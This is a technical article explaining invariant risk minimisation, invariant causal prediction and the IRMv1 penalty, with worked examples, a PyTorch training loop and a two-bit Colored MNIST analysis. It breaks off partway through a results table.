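# Invariant risk minimisation and what domain generalisation benchmarks show

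## Learning from data collected in several environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training machine-learning models to keep working when conditions change. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) introduced it. The method takes training data from several sources, such as different hospitals or cameras, and looks for features on which the same prediction rule is best in every source. IRM belongs to a branch of machine learning called domain generalisation, where its record is mixed. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) released a test suite named DomainBed and found that well-tuned ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had also co-written the IRM paper with Arjovsky and Bottou.

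### Risk and ordinary training

A predictor $f$ is a function that predicts a label $y$, say the animal in a photograph, from an input $x$, say the photograph itself. It is often useful to split the predictor into two parts, $f = w \circ \phi$. The featurizer $\phi$ turns the input into features, which are numbers that summarise it, and the classifier $w$ turns those features into a prediction. In a neural network the classifier is usually the last layer and the featurizer is everything before it.

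A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction against the true label, with higher scores for worse predictions. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss over the distribution $P(X,Y)$ that the examples come from. Nobody has access to that whole distribution, so training uses the average loss on the $n$ examples in hand:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Ordinary training amounts to empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the predictor with the smallest average loss on the training data. When the data come from several sources, ERM pools them and minimises the average loss over the pool.

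The average loss on the training set is a good guide to the risk only if the training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the data the predictor will later be used on. In the dialogue that closes their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues credit Zoubin Ghahramani with calling this assumption "the big lie in machine learning".

### Cows, camels and spurious features

Arjovsky and colleagues motivate IRM with a thought experiment in which a network has to tell cows from camels, and most of the cow photographs show green pastures while most of the camel photographs show deserts. ERM can reach a low training error with a rule that classifies green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. A network that learns this rule fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. The background is a spurious feature because its relation to the label changes across environments, while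 the animal's shape keeps the same relation to the label.

Real systems make this mistake. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) put photographs of cows through a commercial recognition service. The service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence for a cow in an alpine pasture. Its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore, but no animal.

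They also measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from those locations and 41.04% of pictures from nine locations it had never seen. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so a change in the animals probably does not explain the gap. Cropping every picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error still more than doubled at new locations, which suggests that scenery is only part of the problem. The cameras also differed in other ways, such as whether they used infrared or a white flash.

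A learning algorithm can detect that the background is unreliable if the pictures are labelled by where they came from. Suppose that 80% of the cows in pictures from one country stand on grass, and 90% in pictures from another. Comparing the two collections reveals that the link between grass and cows is strong but varies, while the link between shape and cows stays the same. If equal numbers from each are mixed without labels, only the average of 85% remains, and the algorithm cannot distinguish grass from a dependable clue that is present 85% of the time.

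Yet shuffling is standard practice, because it makes the training and test sets alike. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits. The original data, from the US standards agency NIST, came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST shuffled this data so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers, which discarded the information about what is stable from one writer to the next.

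### Environments and the worst case

An environment is one source or condition of data collection, with its own distribution $P(X^e, Y^e)$ of inputs and labels. Many papers use the word "domain", with the same meaning. A predictor has a separate risk $R^e(f)$ in each environment $e$. The learner sees data from a few training environments, $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$, and wants to do well across a much larger set, $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. Arjovsky and colleagues express this aim as a small worst-case risk:

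$$R^{OOD}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f).$$

The superscript stands for "out of distribution". The larger set includes hypothetical environments, and "Invariant Risk Minimization" mentions one in which the Sun is switched off.

No algorithm can keep this maximum small if environments may differ in any way at all. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives a simple example in which the pictures stay the same, but from tomorrow every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. Nothing in today's training data would reveal the change. Every method therefore has to assume that something stays constant between the training environments and the new one, and the methods differ mainly in what they assume.

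A worst-case standard can also favour a predictor that is less accurate in milder cases. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) rework the cow example with backgrounds that match the animal 95% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. A predictor that ignores the background is the best choice for a place where the match has fallen to zero. Where backgrounds still match more than half the time, it may well be less accurate than a predictor that uses them.

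Domain generalisation means learning from several labelled training environments to predict well in another, without any data from it. In practice, researchers hide one environment, train on the rest and report accuracy on the hidden one. This is less demanding than the maximum above. Domain adaptation is easier because the learner also gets data from the test environment, usually without labels.

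Unlabelled test data can help correct for covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the relation from input to label, $P(Y \mid X)$, unchanged. If $q(x)$ is the density of inputs in training and $p(x)$ the density at test time, the learner can weight each training example by $p(x)/q(x)$ and run ERM on the weighted data. Dive into Deep Learning explains that estimating this ratio requires inputs from both distributions but no test labels. In domain generalisation the learner has no test inputs, so it cannot use this correction. The correction would also fail for kinds of input that never occur in training, where the ratio is infinite.

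In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved that under covariate shift IRM and ERM arrive at the same solution as data accumulate, with neither clearly better on finite samples. They reach different solutions when a hidden common cause (a confounder) affects both input and label, or when the task is anticausal, meaning that the input is an effect of the label. ERM may often do well on labelled photographs. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that people produce these labels by looking at the pictures, and if they label in the same way everywhere, $P(Y \mid X)$ hardly changes. This reasoning does not apply to an X-ray labelled from a biopsy of the same patient, because the label did not come from the image.

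### Structural equations and interventions

To state which changes between environments are allowed, this literature borrows a tool from the study of causation. A structural equation model gives each variable an equation that computes it from its direct causes and some independent noise. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, for example by fixing a variable at a constant, and each intervention produces a new environment. Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables:

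$$X_1 \leftarrow \text{Gaussian}(0,\sigma^2), \quad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \text{Gaussian}(0,\sigma^2), \quad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \text{Gaussian}(0,1).$$

Here $X_1$ is a cause of the target $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of it. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Least-squares regression of $Y$ then gives these coefficients:

| Variables in the regression | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
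|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on the cause, $X_1$, stays the same across environments. ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments puts a weight of 15/16 on $X_2$ and 1/16 on $X_1$, because $X_2$ carries less noise and predicts $Y$ better in both. If an intervention then sets $X_2$ to one million, the ERM predictor returns about 940,000 whatever $Y$ is, while the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ works as before. That rule is the only one with a finite worst-case risk, provided that interventions don't change the expected value of $Y$ given its direct causes and keep the noise in $Y$ within bounds.

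### Invariant causal prediction

The regression on causes is stable, so a statistician might run the inference backwards and use stability to find the causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, built a method on this idea. They assume that some set $S^*$ of the measured variables predicts the target through one linear equation in every environment,

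$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e,$$

where only the variables in $S^*$ have non-zero coefficients, and where the noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of those variables and has the same distribution everywhere. The direct causes of $Y$ form such a set if nobody intervenes on $Y$ itself and no hidden variable confounds the relation. The user does not need to know which variables the interventions touched. The procedure runs as follows:

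1. For every subset of the variables, test whether a regression of $Y$ on that subset has the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in all environments. A fast version fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the errors have equal means and variances in each environment.
2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject.
3. Return the variables that all the surviving subsets have in common.

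The intersection in the last step gives the method its guarantee. The true set $S^*$ is among the candidates, and a test at level $\alpha$ rejects it with probability at most $\alpha$. If the test does not reject $S^*$, the intersection is a subset of $S^*$. The output $\hat{S}$ therefore satisfies $P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \geq 1-\alpha$.

In one of the paper's examples, the true causes are $X_2$ and $X_3$, and the second environment has an intervention on $X_3$. The subset $\{X_3\}$ fails because its coefficient differs between the environments. The subset $\{X_4\}$ has similar coefficients in both but fails because its error variance differs. Only $\{X_2, X_3\}$ and $\{X_2, X_3, X_4\}$ pass, and their intersection is the set of true causes.

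The guarantee covers false inclusions but not omissions. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes the test and the method returns no variables. Gu and colleagues note that the method can also easily return the empty set with several environments if there are too few interventions.

Still, the method has worked on real data. Peters and colleagues applied it to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 samples of normal yeast as one environment and strains with a single deleted gene as the other. They could check eight of the cause-and-effect pairs it proposed against held-out deletions, and six were correct. Random guessing is right 9.2% of the time, and only one or two of the top eight pairs from each rival method were correct. Eight pairs is a small sample, but with a looser threshold for how well the model must fit, 9 of 21 pairs were correct, which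 is a lower rate but still far above chance.

The number of subsets to test is a serious obstacle to wider use. A set of $p$ variables has $2^p$ subsets. In a study of American school pupils with 13 recorded attributes, that meant 8,192 subsets, of which the method accepted 1,565. The yeast analysis had to limit the candidates to ten genes per target and consider at most three at a time. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 variables and about $10^{236}$ subsets. A better search algorithm is unlikely to solve this problem in general, because Gu and colleagues proved that deciding whether any non-empty subset has the same non-zero regression coefficients in two environments is NP-hard, even for linear models. No algorithm can solve every such case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

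The requirement of equal noise across environments is another restriction. In the three-variable example above, the errors of the regression on $X_1$ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so with enough data the test rejects even the true cause. Arjovsky and colleagues also object that the method handles only linear models, although Peters and colleagues sketch a nonlinear version.

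Even with a faster search or a more forgiving test, the method would not work on images, because it chooses among variables that somebody has already measured and requires the causes to be among them. Given a table with columns for body shape, background colour and air temperature, it could in principle pick out body shape by testing the eight subsets of columns. A photograph contains only pixels, and no selection of them amounts to "shape", since a pixel that falls on the cow's flank in one picture may fall on grass in the next. Causal relations hold between the things in front of the camera, which the pixels record only indirectly. A method for images therefore has to construct the stable features from the pixels, which is the featurizer's role in IRM.

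## The invariance principle and the objective built on it

IRM needs a definition of stability that covers learned features as well as measured variables. Arjovsky and colleagues base their definition on which classifier works best on top of the features.

### Invariant predictors

A predictor $w \circ \phi$ is invariant across a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ if no other classifier would do better on the same features in any of them:

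$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \phi) \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}.$$

Suppose a team in each country uses the same featurizer and trains its own classifier on unlimited local data. If the features describe the animal's shape, the teams can all settle on one classifier. If the features describe the background, the teams will generally disagree about how strongly grass suggests a cow.

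For the usual loss functions this comes down to a condition on averages. Under squared loss, the expected loss of predicting $c$ for inputs with feature value $h$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y^e - c)^2 \mid h] = \mathrm{Var}(Y^e \mid h) + (\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid h] - c)^2.$$

Only the second term depends on $c$, so the best prediction is the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid h]$. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, leads to the same answer. If a yes/no label is "yes" with probability $p$, the expected loss $-p\log c-(1-p)\log(1-c)$ is smallest at $c=p$, and $p$ is the mean of a label coded as 0 or 1. One classifier can therefore be optimal in every environment exactly when

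$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \phi(X^e)=h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

for every pair of environments and every value $h$ that occurs in both. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, prove this equivalence for classifiers of unrestricted form.

The words "occurs in both" leave a loophole. Suppose each hospital's scanner prints the hospital's name on its X-rays and the features include that name. Then no feature value occurs in more than one hospital, so the condition holds automatically. The classifier can use a separate rule for each hospital and still count as invariant.

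The condition also concerns only the mean of $Y$ given the features. Patel (2026) notes in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that this is strictly weaker than requiring the whole conditional distribution to match across environments. The two requirements are equivalent for yes/no labels, because the mean determines the distribution.

### The IRM problem

An invariant predictor can be useless. If half the pictures in every environment show cows, a featurizer that returns the same number for every picture passes the test, with a classifier that always answers "50% cow". IRM therefore asks for the most accurate of the invariant predictors:

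$$\min_{\phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \circ \phi \ \text{being invariant across } \mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

Without the constraint, the IRM objective would be ERM on equal amounts of data from each environment. The constraint makes it a two-level problem, because checking a single candidate featurizer requires solving a separate training problem in every environment. This is impractical for a neural network, so the practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a gradient penalty.

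The three-variable example from the previous section, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, can be solved by hand. Regression on both inputs violates the constraint because its coefficients differ between the two training environments. Among linear features, only two predictors satisfy the constraint, $\hat{Y}=X_1$ and the constant $\hat{Y}=0$. Their average squared errors are 15 and 30, so IRM selects $\hat{Y}=X_1$.

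The table compares these two rules with the ERM rule and with two forms of worst-case training. The last column is the error in a new environment where the noise variance is 15 and an intervention has set $X_2$ to 0.

| Rule | Coefficients on $X_1$, $X_2$ | Average training error | Error with $X_2$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on pooled data | 1/16, 15/16 | 0.94 | 28.2 |
| Smallest maximum error | 1/21, 20/21 | 0.94 | 28.6 |
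| The same, less the variance of $Y$ | 1/11, 10/11 | 0.95 | 27.4 |
| Invariant rule | 1, 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Constant zero | 0, 0 | 30 | 30 |

The invariant rule has sixteen times the training error of the ERM rule, so minimising training error alone would not select it. After the intervention, the ERM rule is hardly better than always predicting zero.

### Why worst-case training and feature matching miss the rule

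Worst-case training, also called robust training, minimises the largest error over the training environments. In the example, it fits the noisier environment, where errors are larger, even though its objective seems close to the real aim of keeping the largest error small over all environments. Subtracting a baseline from each environment's error can prevent noisy environments from dominating, but with the variance of $Y$ as the baseline, the solution fits the quieter environment instead.

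No other choice of baselines would help. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training errors, whatever the baselines. Fitting either environment alone puts most of the weight on $X_2$, so fitting any weighted average of the two does too, with a coefficient between 10/11 and 20/21.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" describes robust training as interpolation, which works for noise levels between those in training, and IRM as extrapolation, which works for all noise levels. The example supports this only in part. If $X_2$ keeps its original equation, the ERM rule has a lower error than the invariant rule at every noise variance above about 0.88, including values far above 20. The invariant rule has the lower error when the noise is very small or when something disturbs $X_2$.

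Another family of methods, common in domain adaptation, looks for features that have the same distribution in every environment. This excludes $X_1$, whose variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The only linear feature that meets this condition is the constant zero. A nonlinear feature such as the sign of $X_1$ also meets it, but is not invariant in IRM's sense, because the best prediction given a positive sign is about 2.5 in the first environment and 3.6 in the second.

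Matching features is also risky when the proportion of positive cases differs between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a source environment where 50% of cases are positive and a target where 90% are. If the features are matched, a classifier must label the same share of cases positive in both. If that share is 50%, its accuracy in the target cannot exceed 60%, even if a classifier trained on the source alone would have transferred perfectly.

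A refinement matches the distribution of features across environments separately for each value of the label. In the three-variable example, this selects the wrong input, the effect $X_2$. Given $Y$, $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1 in both environments, so its distribution matches. The cause $X_1$ is excluded because its variance given $Y$ is 5 in one environment and 10 in the other.

### Invariance and causation

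In the example, the rule IRM selects uses only the cause of $Y$. Arjovsky and colleagues state without proof that this holds generally. Their full set of environments contains every intervention that keeps the causal graph free of cycles and respects the limits described earlier on the mean and noise of $Y$. They claim that a predictor is invariant across this set if and only if it has the lowest worst-case risk, and if and only if it predicts from the direct causes of $Y$ alone.

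The claim depends on the set of environments being that large. Suppose only the distribution of $X_1$ changes between environments, while the noise in $Y$ keeps a variance of 10. The regression on both inputs then has coefficients 1/11 and 10/11 in every environment. This regression is invariant even though it uses an effect of $Y$, and its error is 0.91, compared with 10 for the rule that uses only the cause.

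Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, generalise this point. They define a "stable blanket", an invariant set that may include effects of $Y$ but excludes any direct effect that can be intervened on and everything downstream of it. For any fixed intervention of the kind they allow, predicting from the stable blanket is at least as accurate as predicting from the direct causes. Using only the direct causes can therefore reduce accuracy when certain effects are known to stay undisturbed.

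Invariance does not uniquely identify the direct causes of $Y$, even when the environments disturb everything. Patel assumes that a set of variables is not invariant across the environments if it contains an effect of $Y$ or omits a direct cause. The invariant sets are then exactly those that contain all the direct causes and no effects, direct or indirect. They can also contain irrelevant variables, so the direct causes are only the smallest invariant set. This matters for discovering causes but hardly for prediction, because the extra variables carry no information about $Y$ once the direct causes are known.

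Testing for invariance on finite samples is harder. In Patel's simulations, two natural test designs wrongly rejected invariant sets 49% and 100% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%.

### When solving IRM minimises the worst case

The link between invariance and worst-case risk has firmer support. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) assume that a known subset of variables, $X_S$, has the same relation to $Y$ in every environment. They prove that the predictor $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]$ minimises the worst-case squared error over all distributions that share this relation.

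The reason is that every environment has a counterpart in which $X_S$ and $Y$ have the same joint distribution but the other variables are pure noise. No predictor can beat $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]$ in the counterpart, and that predictor has the same error in both environments. The result assumes that the relation also holds in the test environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that training data cannot confirm this assumption.

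They also studied average error in a model where the strength of an effect of $Y$ varies randomly between environments. If the mean strength is zero, the invariant predictor has lower average error over new environments than a predictor fitted to the pooled data. If the mean is not zero, the invariant predictor has lower average error only when the strength varies enough.

IRM has to find the stable features itself. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give conditions under which an exact solution of the IRM problem still minimises the worst-case risk. They split the input into a stable part $X_1$ and a remainder $X_2$, and their environments are all the distributions with one fixed $P(Y \mid X_1)$. The featurizer and classifier can be any continuous functions. For squared loss the theorem requires that:

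1. every featurizer that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments;
2. the training environments together cover every possible value of $X_1$;
3. the features have more dimensions than $X_1$;
4. the probability density of $Y$ given $X_1$ is continuous.

The main step of the proof shows that a featurizer invariant across all environments cannot depend on $X_2$. Suppose that it gives different features for two values of $X_2$, $a$ and $b$, at the same $X_1$. In some environment, $X_2$ is $a$ when $Y$ is high and $b$ when $Y$ is low, and in another the reverse is true. The same feature then corresponds to a high $Y$ in one environment and a low $Y$ in the other, so the featurizer is not invariant. By the first condition, IRM can therefore use only featurizers that depend on $X_1$ alone. The best predictor of that form is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1]$, which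 has the lowest worst-case risk.

For classification with cross-entropy, the fourth requirement is replaced by the requirement that at least two labels be possible at every value of $X_1$. The cow example may violate this. If an animal's shape determines whether it is a cow, no environment can make the background a misleading predictor of the label at a given shape, and the proof fails.

The result depends mainly on the first condition, which assumes that the training environments already expose every unstable feature. Toyota and Fukumizu do not settle when this holds in their setting, and the theorem does not specify how many environments are needed. They also require the whole distribution of $Y$ given the features to match across environments, so the theorem does not cover the three-variable example, where the noise changes. It also does not cover IRMv1, which solves the problem only approximately.

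### The philosophical case for invariance

The goal in these theorems is worst-case performance, but *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) gives a broader reason to pursue invariance. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM paper, argues that likelihood, which language models are trained to maximise, is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Improbable things happen every day, as when somebody wins a lottery. And if a training corpus repeats often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, a model that fits the corpus well will assign the statement a high probability. People would believe it only if newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias independently agreed.

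The proposed alternative comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who defined an objective fact as one that stays the same under all admissible transformations. In special relativity, for example, the length of an object depends on the observer's motion, but the space-time interval between two events does not. Lopez-Paz adds the practical argument that stable relations remain useful when circumstances change, and also argues from the history of science. Fresnel's equations for reflected light survived in Maxwell's theory after physicists had abandoned the ether that Fresnel believed in. The relation between quantities lasted, and IRM likewise looks for a relation between features and label that is stable across environments, which correspond to Nozick's transformations.

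Lopez-Paz acknowledges a difficulty with the analogy, which is that somebody has to decide which transformations are admissible. Nozick thought that scientists settle this gradually, revising their facts and their transformations together. A learning algorithm with a fixed set of training environments has no such process, and an error common to all of those environments would look invariant. Lopez-Paz also considers the objection that a model with enough data would be trained on every correlation in every environment and need no separate principle, and replies that the world keeps producing new environments.

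Lopez-Paz sketches a procedure in which a language model answers a question from several perspectives and then extracts what the answers share, but reports no experiments with it. Lopez-Paz also concedes that the evidence for an advantage of IRM over ERM "was limited". The paper gives two reasons: a label supplies only a few bits of information about which mechanism produced it, and the two-level problem is so hard to solve that researchers turned to approximations such as IRMv1.

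## How the practical method, IRMv1, works

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect a single number, the loss, and adjusts the parameters to lower it. The IRM constraint does not fit this procedure because it either holds or fails. IRMv1 instead adds a differentiable penalty to the loss. Arjovsky and colleagues derived this penalty for linear regression and then extended it to other losses and to neural networks.

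### From constraint to penalty

The derivation starts by adding a term to the training error that is zero when the classifier is optimal and positive otherwise:

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[ R^e(w \circ \phi) + \lambda\, D(w, \phi, e) \Big].$$

Here $D$ measures how far $w$ is from being the best classifier for the features in environment $e$, and $\lambda \geq 0$ sets the weight of $D$ relative to the error. With $\lambda = 0$ the objective is ERM. The next step is to find a suitable $D$.

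Suppose the classifier is linear and the loss is the squared error. The best weights in environment $e$, written $w^e_\phi$, then solve the normal equations of least-squares regression:

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(X^e)\phi(X^e)^\top]\, w = \mathbb{E}[\phi(X^e)\,Y^e].$$

An obvious choice for $D$ is the squared distance between $w$ and $w^e_\phi$. The three-variable example, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, shows why this fails. Let the features be $X_1$ and $cX_2$, so that $c$ controls how much of the effect $X_2$ gets through, and let the classifier be $w = (1, 0)$, which uses only the first feature. The invariant solution is $c = 0$. In the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$, the best weights are $1/11$ and $10/(11c)$, so the squared distance is

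$$\frac{100}{121}\left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right) \quad \text{for } c \neq 0.$$

The distance is 1.7 at $c = 1$, 83 at $c = 0.1$ and 8,265 at $c = 0.01$. At $c = 0$ the second feature vanishes, the best weight on $X_1$ is 1, and the distance drops to zero. The penalty therefore grows without limit as $c$ approaches the correct value of 0, and gradient descent would move $c$ away from it. This happens because the regression compensates for a shrinking feature with a growing weight. Arjovsky and colleagues found that even severe regularisation of the regression did not fix the problem.

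Their solution is to leave the normal equations unsolved and measure how badly $w$ violates them:

$$D_{lin}(w, \phi, e) = \big\| \mathbb{E}[\phi(X^e)\phi(X^e)^\top]\, w - \mathbb{E}[\phi(X^e)\,Y^e] \big\|^2.$$

In the example this comes to $100c^2$ in the first environment and $400c^2$ in the second. Both are smooth curves with their minimum at $c = 0$. Like the distance, $D_{lin}$ is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal in environment $e$.

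### Fixing the classifier at 1.0

The new penalty can be reduced without dropping the spurious features. If the featurizer multiplies all its features by $\gamma$ and the classifier divides its weights by $\gamma$, every prediction stays the same but the penalty is multiplied by $\gamma^2$. Making the features a hundred times smaller would therefore cut the penalty by a factor of 10,000.

Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing the classifier in advance and training only the featurizer. In principle, this does not limit the predictions the model can make, because a flexible featurizer can transform its output to suit any fixed non-zero classifier. The simplest choice of classifier is the number 1.0, which multiplies the featurizer's output by one, so the featurizer outputs the prediction itself.

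It may seem odd that such a trivial classifier can reveal anything about invariance. The justification is a theorem about linear predictors with convex, differentiable losses. Let $v$ be the vector of coefficients that a predictor puts on the inputs. The theorem states that some linear featurizer and classifier make $v$ an invariant predictor if and only if

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{in every environment } e.$$

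The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes when the whole predictor is scaled up slightly. A linear predictor therefore passes if scaling it up or down would not lower its risk in any environment.

In the three-variable example, the condition for $v = (v_1, v_2)$ is

$$\sigma^2\,(v_1^2 + 2v_1v_2 + 2v_2^2 - v_1 - 2v_2) + v_2^2 = 0.$$

In each environment, the equation's solutions form an ellipse through the origin. The equation can hold at both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ only if the bracket and $v_2^2$ are both zero, which leaves $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$. These are the constant rule and the causal rule, the same two candidates the exact constraint allows. Because the solutions are separate points, the penalised objective is not convex, and the result of training can depend on the starting point.

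### The objective and its training loop

For squared loss, the derivative of $R^e(w \cdot \phi)$ with respect to $w$ at $w = 1$ is $2\,\mathbb{E}[(\phi(X^e) - Y^e)\,\phi(X^e)]$, which is twice the violation of the normal equation for a single feature. The same derivative exists for other differentiable losses, so Arjovsky and colleagues use it as the general penalty:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(\phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \phi) \right\|^2. \qquad \text{(IRMv1)}$$

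If the network has several outputs, such as a score for each class, the same 1.0 multiplies all of them.

In yes/no classification, the penalty depends on how confident the predictions are. Let $h$ be the network's raw score for an example, $p(h)$ the probability it implies, and $Y$ the label coded as 0 or 1. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient is $\mathbb{E}[(p(h) - Y)\,h]$, which is positive if the scores are too far from zero for the environment and negative if they are too close to zero. If a network trained on pooled data learns to rely on the background, its scores will be too close to zero in an environment where the background is more reliable than average and too far from zero in one where it is less reliable, so the penalty is positive in both.

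Every invariant predictor passes this test. As Kamath and colleagues show, if rescaling the predictions lowered the risk in some environment, the original classifier would not have been optimal there. But some non-invariant predictors also pass. For example, a network that outputs zero for every input has a zero gradient, even where the average label is not zero and another constant would predict better. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the error term to rule out such cases, but left open whether the two terms together would rule out all other non-invariant predictors. Kamath and colleagues later found some that they do not rule out.

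Squaring a gradient estimated from one small random batch overestimates the penalty on average. If $\hat{g}$ is an unbiased estimate of the gradient $g$, then $\mathbb{E}[\hat{g}^2] = g^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{g})$. Multiplying the estimates from two independent batches from the same environment removes this bias, because $\mathbb{E}[\hat{g}_1\hat{g}_2] = g^2$. The product can be negative for a particular pair of batches, even though the true penalty cannot.

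In PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, the training loop is short:

```python
scale = torch.tensor(1.0, requires_grad=True)   # the fixed classifier

for step in range(num_steps):
    risk, penalty = 0.0, 0.0
    for env in environments:
        x, y = env.random_batch()
        losses = loss_fn(scale * model(x), y)    # one loss per example
        g1 = autograd.grad(losses[::2].mean(), scale, create_graph=True)[0]
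        g2 = autograd.grad(losses[1::2].mean(), scale, create_graph=True)[0]
        risk = risk + losses.mean()
        penalty = penalty + g1 * g2
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    (risk + lam * penalty).backward()
    optimizer.step()
```

The loop splits each batch in half to get the two gradient estimates. The optimiser updates only the parameters of `model`, so `scale` stays at 1.0. `create_graph=True` is necessary because training differentiates the penalty, which is itself built from derivatives. Unlike the exact IRM problem, IRMv1 doesn't require training a separate classifier in each environment.

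### A test on synthetic regression data

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on a larger version of the three-variable example, in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have ten dimensions. Three environments, with noise settings of 0.2, 2 and 5, supplied 1,000 samples per experiment. Three yes/no choices produced eight variants of the problem:

- A hidden variable influences $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$, or there is no such variable.
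- The learner sees the inputs directly, or sees them after a rotation that mixes causes and effects in every column.
- The noise in $Y$ changes between environments, or the noise in $X_2$ does.

Because of the rotation, selecting columns, as invariant causal prediction does, cannot isolate the causes. The rotation is a simple linear stand-in for the way pixels mix information about objects.

Because the true coefficients were known, each method could be scored on how accurately it recovered them. One score was the squared error on the weights of the causes, and the other was the size of the weights on the effects, which should be zero. IRMv1 was the most accurate on both scores in all eight variants, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of ERM. Invariant causal prediction rejected most of the variables, so it made small errors on the effects but large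 ones on the causes.

The experiment used the environment with noise setting 5 to choose $\lambda$. This was legitimate because that environment was one of the three training environments and the scores came from the known coefficients. The results are good evidence that the penalty works when the data come from a linear model close to the one used in the derivation. The experiment did not test whether the penalty works for a neural network.

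### Digit and colour as two bits

The original test for neural networks was Colored MNIST, a version of MNIST with red and green digits. The label depends on the digit's shape, but colour predicts it better in the training data. Kamath and colleagues reduced the problem to two bits, so the penalty can be calculated by hand.

The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The digit bit $X_1$ disagrees with $Y$ in 25% of cases in every environment. The colour bit $X_2$ disagrees with $Y$ in a fraction $\beta$ of cases, with $\beta = 0.1$ in one training environment and $\beta = 0.2$ in the other. For the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\hat{y} - y)^2$, a predictor $\phi$ has zero gradient if $\mathbb{E}[(\phi - Y)\,\phi] = 0$.

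Consider a rule that predicts from colour alone, $\phi = cX_2$. Since $X_2^2 = 1$ and $\mathbb{E}[X_2Y] = 1 - 2\beta$, its gradient is

$$c^2 - c\,(1 - 2\beta) = c\,\big(c - (1 - 2\beta)\big).$$

Apart from $c = 0$, the gradient is zero only at $c = 0.8$ in the environment where colour is wrong 10% of the time, and only at $c = 0.6$ in the one where it is wrong 20% of the time. So the only colour rule that passes in both environments is the one that always predicts zero. For a digit rule $\phi = dX_1$, the gradient is $d(d - 0.5)$ in both environments, so $0.5X_1$ passes in both. Its loss is 0.375, compared with 0.5 for always predicting zero, so the error term favours it.

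Two environments are enough here because the gradient of any fixed rule changes linearly with $\beta$. If it is zero at two values of $\beta$, it is zero at every value, including that of the test environment, where colour is wrong 90% of the time.

These calculations treat the penalty as a strict constraint, but real training uses a finite penalty weight $\lambda$. The table gives the rule $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ that minimises the IRMv1 objective at different values of $\lambda$.

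| $\lambda$ | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Average training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.218 | 0.985 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.253 | 0.646 |
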